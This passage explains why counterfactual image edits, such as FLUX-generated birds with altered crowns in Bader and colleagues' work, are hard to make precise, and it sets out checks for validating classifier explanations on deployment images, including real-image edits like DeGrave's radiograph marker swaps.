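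There is little direct evidence on such scenes, but Bader and colleagues' work on generated birds shows that precise edits are difficult even with one main subject. When they prompted FLUX, a general-purpose image generator, for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated two images together from the same random noise, one of a blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. They kept the two similar in the early steps of generation so that the crown carried over to the blue jay, then let them diverge and discarded the second image.

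This still required a lot of selection. The researchers used only 33 of CUB's 200 species, those that a classifier recognised in every test picture FLUX generated. They paired these with 45 attributes that software could identify reliably, generated 500 pictures for each of the 1,485 pairs, and kept at most the best 50 per pair. After automatic and human checks, 768 pairs remained. The researchers rejected some of the others because the bird already had the attribute, not because the edit had failed. Still, this kind of selection isn't possible for a tool that has to explain a particular patient's image.

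Unlike StylEx's generator, FLUX was not trained together with a classifier, so these results do not measure StylEx's error rate. They do show why a realistic image is not enough to identify which feature the classifier responds to. If an edit meant to change a bird's crown also changes its beak, the classifier may be responding to the beak.

Before trusting counterfactuals made from deployment images, a developer should compare the classifier's scores for the original images and their unedited reconstructions. Specialists who don't know the intended edit should then list every difference they see between the reconstruction and the edited version. Finally, the developer should make the same change in real images without the generative model, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on radiographs. If the classifier's output doesn't change in the real images, the edit explains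 only how it responds to generated ones.
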